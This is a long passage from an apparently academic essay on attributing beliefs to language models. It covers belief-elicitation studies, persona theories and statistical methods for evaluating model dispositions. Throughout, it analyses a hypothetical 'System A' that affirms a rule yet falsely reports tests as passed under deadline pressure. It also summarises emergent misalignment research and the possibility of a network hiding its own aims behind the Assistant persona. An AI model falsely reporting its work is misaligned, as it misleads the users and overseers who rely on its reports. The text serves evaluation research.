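Yamin and colleagues compare decisions with one reported probability. Smolin and Wilder instead treat the belief as a latent variable that every answer, including the reported probability, reflects imperfectly. Wilder worked on both papers, so the papers aren't fully independent.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a survey experiment would produce the higher average response. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. It gave a numerical probability in one, chose a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely" in two, and made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient, in the other 13.

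For each case, the method infers a degree of belief *z* between 0 and 1. The chance of a "yes" to decision *j* is given by

logit Pr(*a*<sub>*j*</sub> = 1 | *z*) = *α*<sub>*j*</sub> + *β*<sub>*j*</sub> logit(*z*),

where logit(*z*) = ln[*z*/(1 − *z*)] is the log-odds used in the Rasch model. Here *z* differs from case to case for a single model, while *α*<sub>*j*</sub> and *β*<sub>*j*</sub> belong to the question. Since *β*<sub>*j*</sub> has to be positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(*z*) = −*α*<sub>*j*</sub>/*β*<sub>*j*</sub>. If *α* = 1.39 and *β* = 2, this happens at *z* = 0.33, and the model says yes 80% of the time at *z* = 0.5. With *α* = 6.93 and *β* = 10 the tipping point is the same, but the model says yes 99.9% of the time at *z* = 0.5. A large *β* therefore describes a system that acts almost as if it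 had a fixed threshold. To keep *z* on the scale of a probability, the method also requires a model's numerical reports to average *z*.

Smolin and Wilder estimated *α* and *β* from most of the cases and used the rest for testing. They inferred *z* for each test case from the three answers about probability and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which measures how often a prediction puts two cases in the right order and is 0.5 for guessing. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and their chance of saying yes rose only weakly and noisily with *z*.

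Fitting the formula to more than one belief per case, or to more flexible curves, didn't improve the predictions. The researchers also ran a harder test, predicting decisions in a domain, a style of question, or both, that they had left out when they fitted the formula. For the best models, these predictions still put cases in nearly the right order and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. This is the most useful result for a developer, who usually wants to know what a system will do in an untested setting. It also strengthens the evidence that models act stably enough to have beliefs, which Goldstein and Levinstein had found inconclusive, at least for single decisions.

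An evaluator may not need all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions from the numerical report alone with predictions from all the other answers, using the ratio

(*c*<sub>report</sub> − 0.5) / (*c*<sub>all</sub> − 0.5),

where *c* is concordance. If the report alone scored 0.90 and all the answers together scored 0.93, for example, the ratio would be 0.93. For the best models it was above 0.9, so simply asking for a probability recovered most of what could be inferred. It recovered much less for weak models. The belief can also shift with the reasoning a model has just written, so an evaluator should ask at the right moment.

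The scores for some weaker models may be too high, because Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which they could read all 16 answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, that left 63% of the Werewolf cases.

### Three ways to ask for the same decision

Twelve of the 13 decisions came in sets of three. The decisions in each set were the same choice described in different terms, so a decision-maker who only maximises the expected result should treat all three alike. In one set about kidney disease, *p* is the probability that the patient has the disease.

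| Instruction | Say yes when | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the patient if the probability is at least 33.3% | *p* ≥ 1/3 | 33.3% |
| A missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm | 2*p* ≥ 1 − *p* | 33.3% |
| A bet gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not | 2*p* − (1 − *p*) ≥ 0 | 33.3% |

Replacing 2 with any number *r* gives a threshold of 1/(*r* + 1). The researchers also used 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

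The strongest models came closest to the instructed thresholds and changed little from one wording to another. Weaker models departed systematically from the thresholds and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to screen a patient. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be ordinary caution about risk, which isn't necessarily irrational.

They also imagine a model that gives an event a 60% chance but turns down a bet on it at 2:1. The bet is worth an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, so the refusal looks incoherent. But an observer can still predict what the model will do if they know that it reliably accepts such bets once its reported probability reaches, say, 70%. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief that they don't hold as probabilities. Their answers would then rank cases in roughly the same order each time, but without using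 the same numerical scale. Attributing degrees of belief to such a model can still be a fairly good way to predict its behaviour, though a user who takes "60%" literally will be misled.

### Bets and updates that don't fit

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They asked each model for its own probability, then gave it the market's probability and asked it to place a bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.6 when the market price implies 0.75 should bet against the event, because a "yes" bet costs more than its expected payout at 0.6.

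No model bet in the direction of its own reported probability more than 79% of the time under any test condition, and the GPT models often made most of their bets in the opposite direction. Yet most models had bet correctly in simple made-up cases such as a fair coin toss. Seeing the market price could have shifted a model's estimate, but a shift from 0.6 part of the way to a price of 0.75 should only shrink the bet, not reverse it.

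However, the bets weren't random. Each model bet in much the same directions when the researchers changed its goal from one payoff formula to another, with correlations of around 85–90%. Something regular was guiding the bets, even if it wasn't the reported probability. A model might, for example, bet on whatever it considers likely and ignore the price. If it reported a probability of 0.6, it would bet on the event even at a price of 0.75. That would be a mistake about betting, and it would leave open whether the model has a stable belief about the event. Smolin and Wilder described each bet only by what the model could win or lose, let the model reason before answering, and tested newer models. Any of these differences could help explain why their results look so much better.

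Pal and colleagues also tested how models respond to new evidence. They gave a model some of a patient's measurements, elicited the probability *p* that the patient had diabetes, and then revealed the rest. Bayes' theorem gives the correct new probability as

*p*\* = *L*<sub>1</sub>*p* / [*L*<sub>1</sub>*p* + *L*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*)],

where *L*<sub>1</sub> and *L*<sub>0</sub> are how likely the model considers the new measurements if the patient does or doesn't have diabetes. If *p* = 0.3, *L*<sub>1</sub> = 0.6 and *L*<sub>0</sub> = 0.2, the new probability should be 0.18/0.32, or about 0.56.

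The models' answers were far from the values their own estimates implied. The typical gap was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the answer given after seeing all the measurements predicted the diagnosis worse than the answer given before. Because the models often refused to state a probability in words, these figures come from the probabilities each model assigned to a single letter, T or F. This left the models no room to reason, and they might respond differently if they could reason first.

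Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several procedures a model can use to take in evidence. They measured how far each one deviated from Bayesian updating, which they call the information processing gap. Some procedures produced almost exactly Bayesian updates. Others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, but these often did better on the task itself. In Pal and colleagues' diabetes test, by contrast, applying Bayes' theorem to a model's own estimates usually gave better predictions than the model's direct answer.

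The two findings are compatible, because Bayesian updating is reliable only if the estimates that go into it are accurate. A forecaster who greatly overestimates how well red skies predict rain will do better if she gives them less weight than her own figures imply. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that the models' probability estimates about the world are partly wrong. Their result also means that departing from Bayes' theorem needn't make a system's actions worse.

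Other studies suggest that coherence depends on the model and on how researchers question it. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger pretrained models updated more consistently with the theorem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities gathered across separate conversations often broke basic rules, such as the rule that they must add up to 1. Stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation, but they still updated their probabilities inaccurately when they didn't use reasoning. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that leading models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same question again, whereas models further trained by researchers on narrow tasks often took incompatible positions. Interpretationists therefore have more reason to attribute beliefs to the leading models than to the narrowly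 trained ones.

Yamin and colleagues found that models whose reported probabilities fit their decisions well did not necessarily report probabilities that were consistent with each other. They tested whether each model's overall probability matched the average implied by its more specific ones. For example, if a model gives a patient a 0.5 chance of being a smoker, and a 0.5 chance of illness if the patient smokes and 0.2 if not, its overall probability of illness should be 0.35. People's judgments don't fully obey the rules of probability either, and we still predict what people will do by attributing beliefs to them.

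An interpretationist can therefore accept a lot of incoherence in a model's probabilities. Poor updating is a bigger problem when predicting what a system will do after it learns something new. Even if an evaluator knows that a medical model gives a patient a 0.3 chance of diabetes, they can't assume the model will respond sensibly to the next test result.

Pal and colleagues found a similar problem when they told models that their answers were wrong. A consistent model should most often defend the answers it is most confident in. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that confidence perfectly predicts which answers a model defends more often, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.59 when they measured confidence by repeated sampling but only 0.04 when they read it from the token probabilities. How well Llama's confidence predicts its behaviour therefore depends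 on how we measure confidence.

### Fitting utilities to choices

Researchers can also infer values by working out which utilities would explain a system's choices. One common method gives each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*<sub>*x*</sub> and a variance *σ*<sub>*x*</sub><sup>2</sup>, because choices are never perfectly regular. The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is then

Pr(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*<sub>*x*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>*x*</sub><sup>2</sup> + *σ*<sub>*y*</sub><sup>2</sup>)],

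where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If each variance is 0.5 and *x* is worth 1 more than *y*, an agent chooses *x* 84% of the time. If *y* is also worth 1 more than *w*, the agent should choose *x* over *w* 98% of the time. An agent that usually preferred *w* to *x* would be going round in a circle, and no set of utilities would fit its choices.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues applied this approach to language models' choices between pairs of described outcomes. They reported that the choices were often coherent enough for utilities to fit them well, and that the fit was better for larger models. They took this as a sign that models develop value systems of their own.

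That conclusion calls for caution. If a model must choose between two outcomes it treats as equal, a slight but regular leaning toward one will look like a preference. This could have happened when Mahajan and colleagues made models rank values. A good fit is also evidence for only part of what economists mean by rational preference. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that Tak and colleagues found widespread violations when they tested language models against the four standard axioms of expected utility. One axiom, independence, requires that someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water. A model could rank sure outcomes consistently and still violate it. Models that used more reasoning before answering violated the axioms less often.

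Utilities fitted to choices between descriptions are also weak evidence of how a system will act. System A would presumably choose "the report is accurate" over "the report contains a false claim" every time. Those choices would give accuracy a high utility, which wouldn't predict the system's 55 false reports.

### What a good fit leaves open

The degree of belief that Smolin and Wilder infer, like the strengths fitted to Systems A and B, needn't be stored anywhere. Suppose a model answered each question about kidney disease by counting the patient's risk factors and comparing the total with a different cut-off for each question. Its answers would fit a single scale, so an observer could infer a probability for every patient, even though the model had only counted risk factors afresh for each question. A representationalist would want to look inside the model to find out whether it stores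 a probability or counts each time, but for an interpretationist the answers could justify attributing a belief in either case. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything.

The fit also applies only to the kind of task tested. Smolin and Wilder chose three quite different subjects, but every case had one unknown yes-or-no fact, evidence in the prompt and a single decision. A coding agent, by contrast, works through hundreds of steps, and its tools may fail along the way. Smolin and Wilder want to see whether belief-based predictions succeed beyond one-off decisions.

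An evaluator could extend this method to System A by treating "the test ran" as the unknown fact. Just before each report, the evaluator would copy the run several times and ask the copies different questions, such as how likely it is that the test ran, whether to accept a bet on it, and whether a colleague should rerun the test before release. If, in the runs that ended in false reports, the answers consistently implied a very low degree of belief that the test ran, it would be hard to call those reports honest mistakes, and the evaluator wouldn't have needed a probe. System A's rule would be harder to assess, with this method or with a probe, because nobody can settle a bet on it.

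## Does the belief belong to the model, the persona or the single conversation?

Combining several answers into one degree of belief, or calling two answers contradictory, assumes that the answers come from the same believer. If one person says the library is open on Sundays and another says it is closed, one of them is wrong, but neither has contradicted herself.

Each of System A's 500 trials began with a fresh context window. In the 100 runs where the system affirmed the rule, it had no tests to report, and in the 55 runs where it filed false reports under the deadline, nobody asked whether it accepted the rule. The table shows an inconsistency only if all these runs count as one believer.

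### The candidates

| Possible holder | What it is | What the 100 affirmations and 55 false reports would show |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The trained weights, whatever text they process | One believer that affirms the rule and often breaks it |
| An instance | The model at work on one conversation or task | 100 instances that affirmed the rule and 55 others that broke it |
| A persona | A character that the model can produce | Perhaps a careful character that affirms the rule and a careless one that appears under pressure |
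| The deployed system | The weights together with the developer's instructions and tools | One product that describes the rule correctly and often breaks it |

To find out whether a single instance contradicts itself, an evaluator has to ask about the rule and set the task in the same conversation. Asking first could act as a reminder, so in some runs the evaluator should ask only after the report.

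### Quasi-beliefs and conversation threads

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers asks what would hold a language model's beliefs, without first settling whether language models have any. He uses the term "quasi-belief", quoted in Congdon (2025), *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted, on a suitable scheme, as that of a believer. Interpretationists offer this condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define his new term. He admits that the condition is easy to meet, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat.

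Congdon objects that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, so "quasi-belief" describes a prediction tied to one context, not a psychological state. But the objection assumes that the same holder has the quasi-beliefs before and after the instruction, which is the point in dispute.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain how Chalmers chooses among the candidates. He wants something that processes the conversation, lasts through it, works as a single system and has coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have. He rejects the model because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. He also rejects a particular computer, because successive replies may come from different data centres and one chip can serve many users at once.

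An instance is a better candidate because it can continue on any hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasting although no single machine contains it. But some products switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers settles on the thread, a series of instances, each taking over the conversation's history from the one before.

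Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models during a conversation also switches minds. As a model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and Claude ended the line with that word. If another model had taken over after the line's opening words, "His hunger", it would have received those words but not the stored results, and might have ended the line with "habit".

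Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, denies that even an instance lasts from one step of a conversation to the next, because only the transcript and the weights connect the steps. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the stored results form a much richer connection. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens. But Beckmann and Butlin also explain that the same model can rebuild almost identical results from the transcript alone, so their answer doesn't fully meet Birch's objection.

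The disagreement could change how we interpret System A. Suppose its software uses one model to plan the work and another to write the report. If the plan affirms the rule and the report breaks it, then on Chalmers's account one thread has been inconsistent, whereas Beckmann and Butlin would find two minds that disagree.

### Role-play

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) deny that a chatbot literally believes anything. They describe it as playing whatever character the text so far suggests. In their view, the underlying model is a simulator with no beliefs or goals of its own, although its characters can appear to have them.

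Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot's character to the object in a game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot can give answers that fit its earlier ones without having picked an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well. Similarly, they think that many characters fit the text at any point, and that the range narrows as the conversation continues.

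On this account, System A's false reports are not literally lies or honest mistakes, because both require beliefs. A chatbot trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may say that France are the champions, as someone with an out-of-date belief would, but Shanahan and colleagues would say that it is playing a knowledgeable person from 2018.

The account mainly concerns base models, which have had no post-training. It adds that a chatbot could commit to one answer by writing its chosen object in hidden notes. It also concedes that once role-play has real effects, for instance through email, the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". This concession covers most of System A's work, since it edits files and sends reports that people rely on.

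### The persona selection model

Post-training makes one character much more prominent than the rest. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a network learns to simulate many personas in pretraining, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They distinguish this character from an "AI assistant", the whole deployed system. They think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant. Anthropic's shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, compares discussing the Assistant's psychology to discussing Hamlet's.

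The evidence offered for the persona selection model includes an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to simple requests, and in unrelated conversations the models then expressed a wish to harm people. The effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code. On this account, training shifts the Assistant towards the sort of character who would give the trained answers. Someone who secretly adds security flaws is probably malicious, but someone who adds them on request may just be following instructions.

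Training a model on statements about a character can also change how the model behaves when it plays that character. One model was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training included no examples of such replies.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a system's behaviour the Assistant explains. The network may only work out what the Assistant would do, or it may have aims of its own and play the Assistant to serve them. Anthropic adds that longer post-training may make future systems less like characters. If the network has its own aims, the Assistant could sincerely accept System A's rule while something else produces the false reports.

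### Can a persona hold beliefs?

A persona has to be fairly definite to count as a believer, and Beckmann and Butlin review evidence from inside models that some personas are. Researchers have found persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or "evil". Shifting the activations along one of these directions changes the model's behaviour on many unrelated subjects.

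Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and averaged each model's activations for each role. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The main dimension ran from roles close to the usual assistant, such as librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon.

Beckmann and Butlin suggest that models tend to settle into a few stable regions of this space, and they reserve the word "persona" for those. A model that plays Charles Darwin is only playing a shallow role. In one study, convincing historical roles left a model's representations of truth largely intact, whereas emergent misalignment changed them more widely. Another study found that a direction for truth depended on the current persona. A truth probe may therefore reveal only what one persona takes to be true, so an evaluator shouldn't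 assume the reading holds for the model in general.

Beckmann and Butlin's main example is "Aura", Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious being that some users believe has emerged from long conversations with a chatbot. In a simulation of such a conversation, Qwen 3 32B's activations drifted steadily away from the assistant end of the main dimension. In a small experiment of their own, Beckmann and Butlin asked the model "who are you?" ten times after such a conversation, and it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. When they edited the stored results from its earlier replies to move them towards the assistant end, it called itself a "language model" all ten times. The persona had apparently persisted partly through those stored results.

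They consider three views of such a conversation to be serious candidates:

- The instance is one believer throughout, and its character changes. People said that Phineas Gage was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod damaged his brain, but he was still the same person.
- The assistant and Aura are two believers, one after the other. Each has more coherent values than the whole conversation does, but Aura begins with access to the assistant's stored states.
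- Aura is one believer in every conversation in which that model produces it. A user who loses an account and brings Aura back has then recovered the same companion, though it remembers nothing.

On the third view, Aura could believe a claim in one conversation and its negation in another, if two users had told it different things. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. But different information from users can't explain why 55 of System A's 100 runs under the deadline ended in a false report and 45 didn't, because all 100 began with the same prompt.

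The third view also requires personas to have clear boundaries, because otherwise nobody could tell when the same persona had returned. Evidence for such boundaries is still limited, and the map of 275 roles comes from a single study of fairly small models.

### Branching a single case

Smolin and Wilder measured how closely instances of one model agree. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 the same kinds of case they had used to infer degrees of belief, such as whether a player in a game was secretly a werewolf. For each of 30 cases per subject, a model wrote five separate openings that reasoned about the question. They then had the model continue each opening five times and report a probability each time, which gave 750 reports for each model and subject.

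They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation within a case that follows the opening:

ICC = *σ*<sub>b</sub><sup>2</sup> / (*σ*<sub>b</sub><sup>2</sup> + *σ*<sub>w</sub><sup>2</sup>).

Here *σ*<sub>b</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance between openings and *σ*<sub>w</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance among reports that share an opening. The ICC would be 0 if the openings made no difference, and 1 if reports differed between openings but never within one. It was typically about 0.5, so about half the variation depended on which reasoning the model had happened to write.

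That result supports treating instances as having their own degrees of belief, but it doesn't show how much they disagree. If both standard deviations are 0.1, the ICC is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5. If both are 0.01, it is still 0.5, although the instances hardly differ. The ICC also leaves out differences between cases, so it can be 0.5 even when every instance agrees that one patient is far more likely to be ill than another.

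In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder wrote 20 openings per case and asked all 16 of their questions after each. As before, they predicted decisions from probability reports and probability reports from decisions. Predictions based on answers from a different opening for the same case were still useful, so instances of one model have much in common. Predictions based on answers from the same opening were usually better, sometimes by a large margin. So neither the model nor the instance is the right level for attributing beliefs for every purpose.

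The choice of level affects how an evaluator should sample. Suppose reports have a standard deviation of 0.1 between openings and 0.1 within each opening. The average of 25 reports from one opening then estimates the model's average for that case with a typical error of about 0.10. Taking one report from each of 25 openings reduces the error to about 0.03. Repeated reports from one opening are better for finding out what one instance believes.

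An evaluator could branch System A's work under the deadline in the same way. They would pause 20 runs just after the test tool fails and continue each one ten times. Suppose 11 of the runs always lead to a false report and the other nine never do. Each instance's behaviour is then settled by the time of the pause, and the rate of 45 in 100 describes the model but no single instance. If every run instead leads to five or six false reports in ten continuations, each instance's behaviour is as mixed as the model's.

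### Can extra holders explain anything away?

Someone defending System A could say that one holder affirmed the rule and another broke it, so neither was inconsistent. Critics of fragmentation complain that adding fragments within one believer makes it too easy to explain away inconsistency, and adding whole believers is even easier. Congdon suggests that if threads exist at all, they exist only at the level of single tokens. A holder that lasts for one token can never contradict itself, but attributing a belief to it doesn't help predict the next token.

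Goldstein and Lederman are interpretationists. According to Beckmann and Butlin, they look for entities whose behaviour we can predict from fairly simple, coherent sets of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. Treating something as a separate holder of beliefs should therefore improve predictions of behaviour that we did not use to identify it. Instances passed a test of this kind when answers from the same conversation opening predicted their behaviour better than answers from a different opening did.

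The claim that System A has a careless persona would also need testing. An evaluator could copy each deadline run just before its report and ask the copy to summarise an unrelated document. Suppose the copies exaggerate in 40 of the 55 runs that end in a false report, but in only five of the other 45. Predicting that a copy exaggerates only when its run ended in a false report would then be right for 80 of the 100 runs, compared with 55 for always predicting that it doesn't. That would be some evidence of a persona with wider effects. If the copies exaggerated equally often in both groups, "careless persona" would only be another name for the false reports.

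### One standard for the product

Even if good evidence showed that conflicting beliefs belonged to different holders, the conflict would still be a fault in the product. If one bank clerk tells a customer that a transfer is free and another charges for it, neither clerk has contradicted herself, but the bank has still failed to do what it said it would.

An evaluator can hold System A to its rule in the same way, without deciding whether the belief belongs to the model, the persona or the conversation. The developer chose the weights, instructions and tools and released them together. Customers can't choose which instance or persona does their work, and a false report misleads them just as much, whichever one wrote it.

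The standard applies to a particular configuration. If the developer permanently adds a line saying that a reviewer will check the work, that creates a different deployed system. Its rate might be close to 95 in 100, but an evaluator would have to test that system with a deadline and a broken tool before relying on that figure.

A charge of hypocrisy depends on who or what holds the belief, because the same believer must have professed the rule and not really held it. System A's table can support that charge only against the model or the deployed system, since no single instance in the table did both.

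## How can an evaluator tell a mixed disposition from noise or a flaw in the test?

System A affirmed its rule in all 100 trials but kept it in only 45 of 100 under the deadline. Those figures count against the deployed system only if they reflect how it tends to behave. They could instead come from chance, the evaluator's phrasing of the task, or a test that measured something else.

The table lists eight rival explanations of a stated-revealed gap, with a comparison that tests each one.

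| Rival explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it for System A |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Run the same prompt many more times | The count changes greatly from one batch to the next |
| Wording | Rephrase the task without changing it | Some phrasings produce accurate reports and others don't |
| Answer format | Change the form the answer has to take | False reports become rare when the report form includes "not run" |
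| Inability | Set the same task without the conflict | It misreads the broken tool's output even with no deadline |
| Misunderstanding | Ask it to apply the rule to described cases | It counts a test that crashed at the start as having run |
| Justified exception | Add or remove only the reason for the exception | It departs from the rule only when the reason applies, and openly |
| Recognition of a test | Remove signs of a test, or compare with real work | Its rate changes |
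| Deliberate misstatement | Ask neutrally about the same fact | It answers that the test didn't run, then reports a pass |

### Chance and repeated runs

Chance alone can't explain System A's gap. If the 100 runs were independent, the standard error of the rate, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] = √(0.45 × 0.55/100) ≈ 0.05.

The rate of 0.45 is far below the perfect score for affirming the rule. Smaller tests give much less certain results. A system that keeps a rule in two runs out of five could plausibly keep it anywhere from 5% to 85% of the time in the long run, and Gu and colleagues had only about five scenarios for each principle.

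Repeating one prompt also measures only the randomness in a model's answers to that prompt. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which a language model graded 20 responses twice and gave the same scores both times. Its reliability was therefore a perfect 1.000, and would have been even if the scores had been wrong.

Rephrasing the prompt can greatly change a test's results. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study of 25 benchmark tasks by Mizrahi and colleagues. In 15 of the tasks, they found pairs of paraphrases that tended to produce opposite rankings of the models.

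### Ten wordings of one task

Suppose the evaluator repeats the deadline setting with ten wordings of the task, running each ten times, and again counts 45 accurate reports in the 100 runs. Very different patterns of results could produce that total.

| Pattern | Accurate reports in ten runs of each wording | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4, 5 | 45 |
| Split | 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 45 |

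In the even pattern, the wording makes no visible difference, and the standard error of 0.05 is about right. (Real counts would be less tidy, since ten independent runs at this rate often give 3 or 6.)

In the split pattern, the runs aren't independent. Once the evaluator has seen one run of a wording, the other nine usually add nothing, so the evaluator has ten pieces of evidence, one for each wording, and should calculate the standard error from the ten rates. Their standard deviation is 0.497, so the standard error is 0.497/√10, or about 0.16. If the ten wordings are a fair sample of those that developers would use, a 95% interval for System A's average rate runs from about 0.09 to 0.81. Treating the 100 runs as independent would give 0.35 to 0.55.

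*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two sources of variation in benchmark scores, and the same calculation works here:

total variance = variance between the wordings' rates + average variance within a wording.

If a wording's rate is *p*, the variance across runs of that wording is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when every run gives the same result and highest when the runs split evenly between the two results.

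| Pattern | Between wordings | Within a wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.0025 | 0.2450 | 0.2475 |
| Split | 0.2225 | 0.0250 | 0.2475 |

Statisticians call these parts variance components. In the even pattern, 99% of the variance lies within wordings, so System A has a mixed tendency under each wording and might or might not report accurately however the developer phrases the task. In the split pattern, 90% of the variance lies between wordings. System A follows its rule every time under four wordings, never under five, and gives mixed results under one. The 45% figure then describes the evaluator's collection of prompts better than it describes what System A will do with any particular prompt.

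The split pattern still belongs in System A's dispositional profile, but the evaluator should first check that the ten prompts set the same task. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires paraphrases to keep the task, its content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring the same. If the four successful prompts ask System A to list the tests it ran, and the five unsuccessful ones ask it to confirm that the tests pass, the evaluator has compared two requests.

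### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is a general method for problems like this. It treats each choice that could have been different, such as the wording, the run or the grader, as a "facet". Researchers first estimate how much variance each facet contributes, then use those estimates to predict how precise another design would be.

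With *V* wordings and *R* runs of each, the variance of System A's average rate is

*σ*<sub>w</sub><sup>2</sup>/*V* + *σ*<sub>r</sub><sup>2</sup>/(*VR*),

where *σ*<sub>w</sub><sup>2</sup> is the component for wordings and *σ*<sub>r</sub><sup>2</sup> the component for runs. In the split pattern, after a standard correction for the small samples, these are 0.244 and 0.028. Running each of the ten wordings 100 times instead of ten would leave the standard error at 0.16, because extra runs don't reduce the first term. Using 50 wordings with two runs each would cut it to 0.07, with no more runs than the original test. In the even pattern, the estimate for wordings comes out slightly below zero, which researchers treat as zero, and extra runs are as useful as extra wordings.

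Comparing several systems adds another complication. If a wording lowers every system's rate by the same amount, their ranking stays the same. But System A might do better than System B with one wording and worse with another. This is an interaction between system and wording. If *σ*<sub>s</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance between systems' true averages and *σ*<sub>sw</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance due to the interaction, then, ignoring variation between runs, the generalizability coefficient is

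*G* = *σ*<sub>s</sub><sup>2</sup> / (*σ*<sub>s</sub><sup>2</sup> + *σ*<sub>sw</sub><sup>2</sup>/*V*).

*G* runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means that the differences between systems would mostly remain with different wordings. If the two variances are 0.01 and 0.04, *G* is 0.20 with one wording and 0.71 with ten.

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) applies the theory to models' apparent preferences. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and repetitive work, in five formats, including forced choices and rates of exchange between outcomes. Three models were excluded from the main analysis because they gave too few usable answers. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the format. The coefficient was 0.348, and Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38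 formats. The study was small and came from a research sprint, and its formats may measure partly different things. Even so, it gives evaluators a strong reason not to infer a model's preferences from a single format.

On a safety benchmark, Messing found that the choice of AI grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while the wording accounted for less than 0.5%. In his safety and political examples, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small. He recommends a small pilot study to find out which parts of the test setup affect the scores.

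Estimates of the coefficient can be very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated it at 0.251 for safety scores across four benchmarks and four kinds of surrounding software, but with only five models, the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.879.

### Format, ability and understanding

Neutral options changed the gaps in Mahajan and colleagues' study, and an agent's report form could have a similar effect. If System A must enter either "passed" or "failed", it can't accurately describe a test that never ran. An evaluator should offer "not run" as an option and also try free-text reports.

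A poor test format can make a model seem to lack an ability it has. RIET Lab tested 12 models on a small moral reasoning benchmark, and its follow-up experiments suggested that the output format and task framing caused a large share of the low scores.

To test for inability, an evaluator removes the conflict and keeps the task the same. System A's deadline trials always combined a deadline with a broken tool, so the evaluator can't tell which one led to the false reports. Suppose System A now gets the same broken tool with no deadline, and only has to state which tests ran. If it is wrong in about half the runs, it probably can't interpret the tool's output, and the deadline may have nothing to do with the false reports. If it is right in 98 of 100 runs, inability is a poor explanation.

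System A could also read the output correctly but misunderstand the rule. It might think that a test has "run" once the command has started, even if the tool then crashes. The evaluator can describe 12 cases, including crashes, skipped tests and results saved from the previous day, and ask System A which ones the rule allows it to report as passed. Consistent mistakes about crashes would suggest a misunderstanding, while correct answers to all 12 would make one unlikely.

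### When an exception is justified

A system can depart from a principle for a good reason. *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, by Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues, distinguishes six notions of moral consistency and argues that inconsistency can be justified and even desirable under each. It treats consistency as a norm that other considerations can override, so a model may depart from it for recognisable moral or contextual reasons, as long as it makes those reasons clear.

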